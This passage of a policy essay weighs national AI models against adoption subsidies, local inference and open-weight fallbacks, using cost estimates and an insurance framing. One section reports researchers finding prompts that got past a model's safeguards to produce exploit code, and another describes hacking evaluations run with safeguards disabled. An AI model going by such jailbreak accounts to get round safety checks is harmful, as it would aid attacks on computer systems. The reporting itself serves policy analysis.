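Many critics would rather spend the money on diffusion, meaning wider use of AI across the economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions more by spreading a general-purpose technology, one useful in many industries, across their economies than by leading the industry that invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemicals, but the United States had a broader base of ordinary mechanical engineers, who put new machinery to work in many trades. On this view, a country gains more from AI by teaching accountants and factory managers to use it than by having its own model.

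The potential gains from using AI are much larger than any likely profit from a national model. Lang and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund forecast that effective adoption would add 4% to world output over ten years. But Ding's cases cover great powers over several decades, and an imported machine tool kept working whatever its maker's government decided. A foreign supplier can switch off a hosted model, so some governments want a national model as insurance.

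China doesn't clearly support either side. BCG presents it as the country that puts adoption first, with a target of more than 70% penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027. But China also makes many of the best open-weight models, and their low prices help adoption, so its record can't show what adoption achieves in a country that builds no models.

BCG's favourite scheme for smaller firms is South Korea's AI Voucher, which gives a firm up to 200 million won (about $140,000) to buy AI tools from approved suppliers. Lang and colleagues write that "evaluations and industry reporting" indicate such vouchers speed up adoption and improve performance, but they don't name an evaluation. TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for ‘AI sovereignty’ are ‘doomed,’ analyst says* reports that broader voucher-style programmes have reached 127,000 businesses. That figure counts the firms that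 took the money, but doesn't show whether they became more productive or whether they would have bought the tools anyway. A convincing study would compare firms that narrowly won a voucher with firms that narrowly missed one.

So the critics hold national models to a standard that, on this evidence, their own alternative hasn't met. Applications can fail as well. Lu and colleagues describe how New York City spent more than $600,000 on a legal chatbot and shut it down because its advice was unreliable, though that loss is small compared with the cost of a national model.

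South Korea's original model contest, at about $350 million, would pay for only 2,500 vouchers at the maximum value, so cancelling it would not have greatly increased adoption. The trade-off is serious for the government's newer frontier project, because the 4.7 trillion won it plans to put in would pay for 23,500 vouchers.

### Steel and the infant industry

Supporters of national models reply that building an industry can require early losses. Under what economists call the infant-industry argument, a government's support for a new producer while it learns is worthwhile if the producer later survives without help and the gains exceed the cost of the support.

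*Against Comparative Advantage* uses South Korean steel as its example. In 1969 the World Bank advised the country to concentrate on machinery rather than steel, because it had no iron ore, little domestic demand for steel and a highly efficient competitor in neighbouring Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan to the steelmaker POSCO. By 1981 the World Bank called POSCO "the world's most efficient producer of steel", and four years later its costs were lower than Nippon Steel's and two-thirds lower than US Steel's.

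POSCO's story is a good warning against treating today's strengths as permanent. A Korean AI team without chips is in some ways like a steelmaker without ore, since both can import the input and learn to use it well. But one success doesn't show how likely others are to succeed. Nigeria's Ajaokuta steelworks, begun about a decade after POSCO, has never reached full production.

Steel also differs from models in ways that affect payback. Buyers pay for every tonne of steel, so an efficient newcomer can find customers even if it isn't the best in the world. Nippon Steel charged for its steel, but Korean AI companies compete with good Chinese open-weight models that cost nothing to download or reuse. POSCO could also spend years learning to make much the same product in the same mill, whereas a model team's product goes out of date while the team is still learning.

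The essay proposes only a fallback that domestic companies could also build on, so POSCO's later dominance of its market is weak evidence for that proposal.

Skill holds its value best, because engineers who have trained one model can train the next, even after the first is obsolete. Lu and colleagues say that well-designed training software can easily double efficiency, and that teams can't buy such software off the shelf for the largest models. They also warn that losing a single lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years. The skills are therefore valuable but easy to lose. SEA-LION's first two models suggest that a country can begin to acquire them without a frontier budget.

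Supporters also expect a national model to give a country more bargaining power, though it probably adds little on price. Ornn found that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost, and that 18 to 22 companies were offering each of several popular open models. A finance ministry negotiating with OpenAI can already cite these alternatives. A national model would improve its position mainly if free releases became scarce.

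## Is owning data centres a better purchase than building models?

Most critics of national models don't mind governments buying some machines. Thorbecke, for example, recommends running foreign models locally in a Taipei Times column. A government would download an open-weight model, install it in a domestic data centre and use it for inference (answering requests). Court files and health records would then stay in the country, and no foreign company could switch the model off.

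This protects against some problems much better than others:

| What goes wrong | Foreign online service | Downloaded foreign model, home machines | Model trained from scratch at home, home machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier or its government cuts off the service | Stops at once | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Foreign authorities want the data | Exposed | Protected if a domestic body runs the machines | Protected if a domestic body runs the machines |
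| Washington restricts chip exports | Little direct effect | Keeps running, but can't expand | Keeps running, but training the next version gets harder |
| The developer stops releasing open models | No effect | Keeps running, but gets no newer versions | No effect |
| The developer tightens its licence | Customer accepts the terms or leaves | Mainly affects newer versions | No effect |

The home-trained model has an advantage only in the last two rows.

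Chip restrictions are a real risk. The founder of Mongolia's Egune AI told Thorbecke that Nvidia chips were very hard to get because of "our difficult neighbors". In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to computing power and capped imports for most other countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), *Sovereign by necessity?*).

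### A public chatbot on ten chips

Portugal offers a good test of local inference. In January 2025 its government opened a chatbot that guides people through more than 2,300 public services using a large technology company's model. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative, built at the University of Lisbon, that runs entirely on local machines. In both systems, search software finds relevant pages on the government's website and a language model writes an answer from them. The Lisbon team used Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 further trained in Portuguese, and compressed it to fit on cheaper chips.

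The team wrote 146 questions, including 21 that the chatbot should have declined, and then wrote a wordier version of each. Llama 3.3 graded each answer from 0 to 5 on how closely it matched a reference answer.

| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Government's commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without search | 3.53 | 3.55 |
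| Llama 3.3 70B without search | 3.29 | 3.45 |

The top two are practically tied, and the grader may have favoured Gervásio because Gervásio was built from the same model that did the grading. The local system also rejected 6% of the questions it should have answered. On short questions, search added 0.61 points, while Portuguese training added only 0.24. Branco and colleagues didn't test plain Llama with search, so a free model with no national training might have done nearly as well.

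They call the system affordable without giving a price. It ran on ten Nvidia L40 chips. Even at the September 2026 rent for the much more powerful H200, $4.56 an hour, ten chips would cost about $400,000 a year. But the service was slow, taking 23 seconds to produce a typical 100-token reply with 100 simultaneous users and a minute with 500. A much smaller version of Gervásio was over six times faster with 500 users, but scored only 2.84 on short questions. A busy national service would therefore need more chips, though a hundred would cost at most $4 million a year at the same rent.

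### Whose chips?

Benaich prefers infrastructure because chips, data pipelines and skilled labour outlast any single model. Chips lose value too, although chip rents have held up well recently. A data centre's building and power supply are probably more durable. They can take years to arrange and can serve several generations of chips.

Governments already favour infrastructure, which made up 80% of new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62% in the previous six months, according to CNAS. But Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of all infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and CNAS concludes that a country that leaves American cloud companies for its own data centres only moves its dependence to another layer of the AI stack.

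Nvidia has an obvious interest in governments buying data centres. James Landay, who co-founded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said the term "sovereign AI" came from Nvidia, "possibly as a motive to sell more chips." Thorbecke cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who expected big orders from the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to help offset Nvidia's lost sales in China. The purchase may still be sensible, but governments should get their estimates of how many chips they need from a source other than Nvidia.

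Depending on Nvidia for chips is also safer than depending on an online model. Installed chips keep working after exports stop, so their owner has time to find other suppliers. That protection is weaker when an American company runs the data centre. Oracle operates Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, and an order from Washington could in principle reach Oracle as quickly as it reaches a model developer.

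The Emirati group G42 shows that a data centre business can be far from independent. It has stepped back from its own Arabic model and now provides infrastructure for the Abu Dhabi cloud and is building Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI. Benaich puts that project at $20 billion and notes that it relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for the wider five-gigawatt campus plan. The business could still be profitable. G42 has also continued to work on models. In September 2025 it and an Abu Dhabi university released K2-Think, built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 (Chavez, 2026, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*).

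"Owning data centres" can mean two very different purchases. A few hundred chips for courts, hospitals and ministries are cheap and have a clear use. A multibillion-dollar campus is an industrial investment that needs paying customers. Without them, the critics' objection about weak returns applies to the campus as much as to an unused model.

### Nineteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

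On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order withheld an ability that anyone could already get by downloading Kimi K2.7.

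The order was also legally new. The Commerce Department had consistently held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order rested partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require one to (S&P Global, 2026).

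On June 26 a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Mythos 5 returned for approved American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners.

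This weakens one part of the case against national models, the premise that a country can count on renting the best foreign models while it concentrates on using them. The other premises still hold. National models trail the frontier and lose value quickly, and none could have replaced Fable 5. Even after the ban, The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence* called state-backed efforts to catch up with the frontier "doomed".

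The immediate harm was probably modest, because the models had been out for three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski describe some businesses that had already built the new models into their work and had to stop mid-task. Buying through a different cloud company didn't help, because the order bound Anthropic and so cut off access on every platform at once.

Governments worry more about the precedent. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski expect Washington to use the power again, partly because an executive order of June 2 had already set up a government review of new models before release. But American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and will lobby hard against long bans.

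### What most countries can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states can control inference but cannot train frontier models. They estimate that a domestic inference system for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an open model for a national language costs single-digit millions, and testing models and training staff costs tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but the Lisbon system suggests that a single service can cost far less.

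The cost of a final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which uses about five megawatts.

They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model on local storage with enough chips to run it. Organisations should regularly practise switching over for critical work. A ban like the one in June would then make services worse without stopping them. For cyber defence, they call a trailing model "a floor, not parity", because it can sort security logs and review code but attackers may have a better model.

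Buying machines does not secure access to the best American models, so they also want governments to negotiate for it, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Anton Leicht likewise argues for deliberately importing frontier AI, and warns in *Import Imperatives* against building models "at all costs". Ukraine has better reasons than most countries to fear dependence, yet it chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for its national model, according to a Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report.

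### Sovereignty as insurance

In *AI and sovereignty* (2026), the economist Tera Allas offers a way to decide how much of this protection to buy. She treats sovereignty as insurance against an unlikely but very damaging event. The value of that insurance depends on how likely the event is and how much worse off the country would be with the next-best alternative. She thinks people underrate the alternatives, which include near-substitutes, other ways of producing the same thing, older technology and, at great expense, rebuilding from scratch. In AI, those might be, respectively, a rival company's model, an open-weight model run on machines in the country, last year's model and a new national model.

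Her main example is Britain's F-35 fighter jets. Britain owns the aircraft, and the government says they have no off switch, but the jets depend on an American-led programme for software updates and spare parts. If Washington withheld them, the fleet would get worse over time. A country running a downloaded American model on Nvidia chips would be in a similar position.

If a programme costs C a year and would avert a loss of L in a cut-off, it breaks even when the yearly chance of a cut-off is C ÷ L. In an invented example, a national model costs €200 million a year and would avert a €4 billion loss. It breaks even at 200 ÷ 4,000, or 5% a year, which means one cut-off every twenty years on average.

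That figure applies only if the country has no other fallback. If the government already holds a good open-weight model that would avert €3 billion of the loss, the national model can save at most the remaining €1 billion. It then breaks even only if the chance of the loss is at least 20% a year. Both models need machines for inference, so the cost of those machines doesn't affect the comparison.

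| Loss that only the national model would avert (invented) | Yearly chance of a cut-off needed to break even |
|---|---|
| €4 billion, with no other fallback | 5% |
| €2 billion | 10% |
| €1 billion | 20% |
| €400 million | 50% |

If the national model is worse than the open model at every important job, it prevents no losses that the open model wouldn't, so it isn't worth having as insurance, however likely the event it is meant to guard against.

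Two adjustments strengthen the case for a national model. Allas points out that a domestic capability can produce skills and bargaining power even if the feared event never happens. If those were worth €50 million a year, the net cost would fall to €150 million and the threshold would fall from 20% to 15%. A government may also reasonably pay more than the break-even price to avoid a ruinous loss, as households do when they insure their homes.

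Nobody has a good estimate of the probability of a long cut-off from every American developer. One ban in 2026 can't establish a yearly rate, and a 19-day loss of two models, with close substitutes still available, is a much smaller event. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own satellite navigation systems to protect against a similar risk, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with Washington, because it could never fully trust assurances about GPS. However, governments can download some AI models for free, and they had no equivalent option with GPS.

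### Will good models stay free?

The calculation therefore depends heavily on open-weight models, the best of which are strong but still behind the leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with leading closed models on hacking tasks. In a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full break-in, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. On 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

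The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would get less out of those models. Hacking may also be an unusually weak area for open models. General benchmarks can mislead in the opposite direction. *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* describes a long-standing suspicion that Chinese developers prepare their models to do well on them. A government can find out how good its fallback is only by testing it on its own work.

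The future supply of open models is less certain. Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose one, including Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Greece's Krikri. But Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that its newer Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", after safety reviews flagged its chemical and biological capabilities. Chavez adds that Alibaba is moving in the same direction with Qwen, which had gained one new national project every quarter in 2025. Other companies have so far filled the gap. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 after Meta's decision, and Google's Gemma and France's Mistral remain available.

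Politics could narrow the choice further. In July, after reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a lobby group wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and companies to defend access to them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement supporting open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. The Chinese government could also stop its companies from releasing their best models. A government can't erase copies of an open model held in other countries, but it can forbid its own companies to use the model and press its allies to do the same, so the think tank CEPA goes too far in arguing that no country can suddenly ban the use of one.

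Running a stored copy still takes hardware. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips, which would cost about $2.6 million a year at the H200 rent. That is a small price for a fallback of this quality, and a government can replace the copy whenever a better one comes out. If free releases stopped, the last good copy would keep working while the country decided whether to train a successor.

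If Meta and Chinese developers stopped releasing open models, a country wouldn't have to train a replacement alone. By Chavez's count, 43 of 50 national language model projects have released their models' weights or plan to, and one strong open model from Korea or Europe could serve as everyone's fallback. A shortage would therefore strengthen the case for a few well-funded open models far more than for one in every country.
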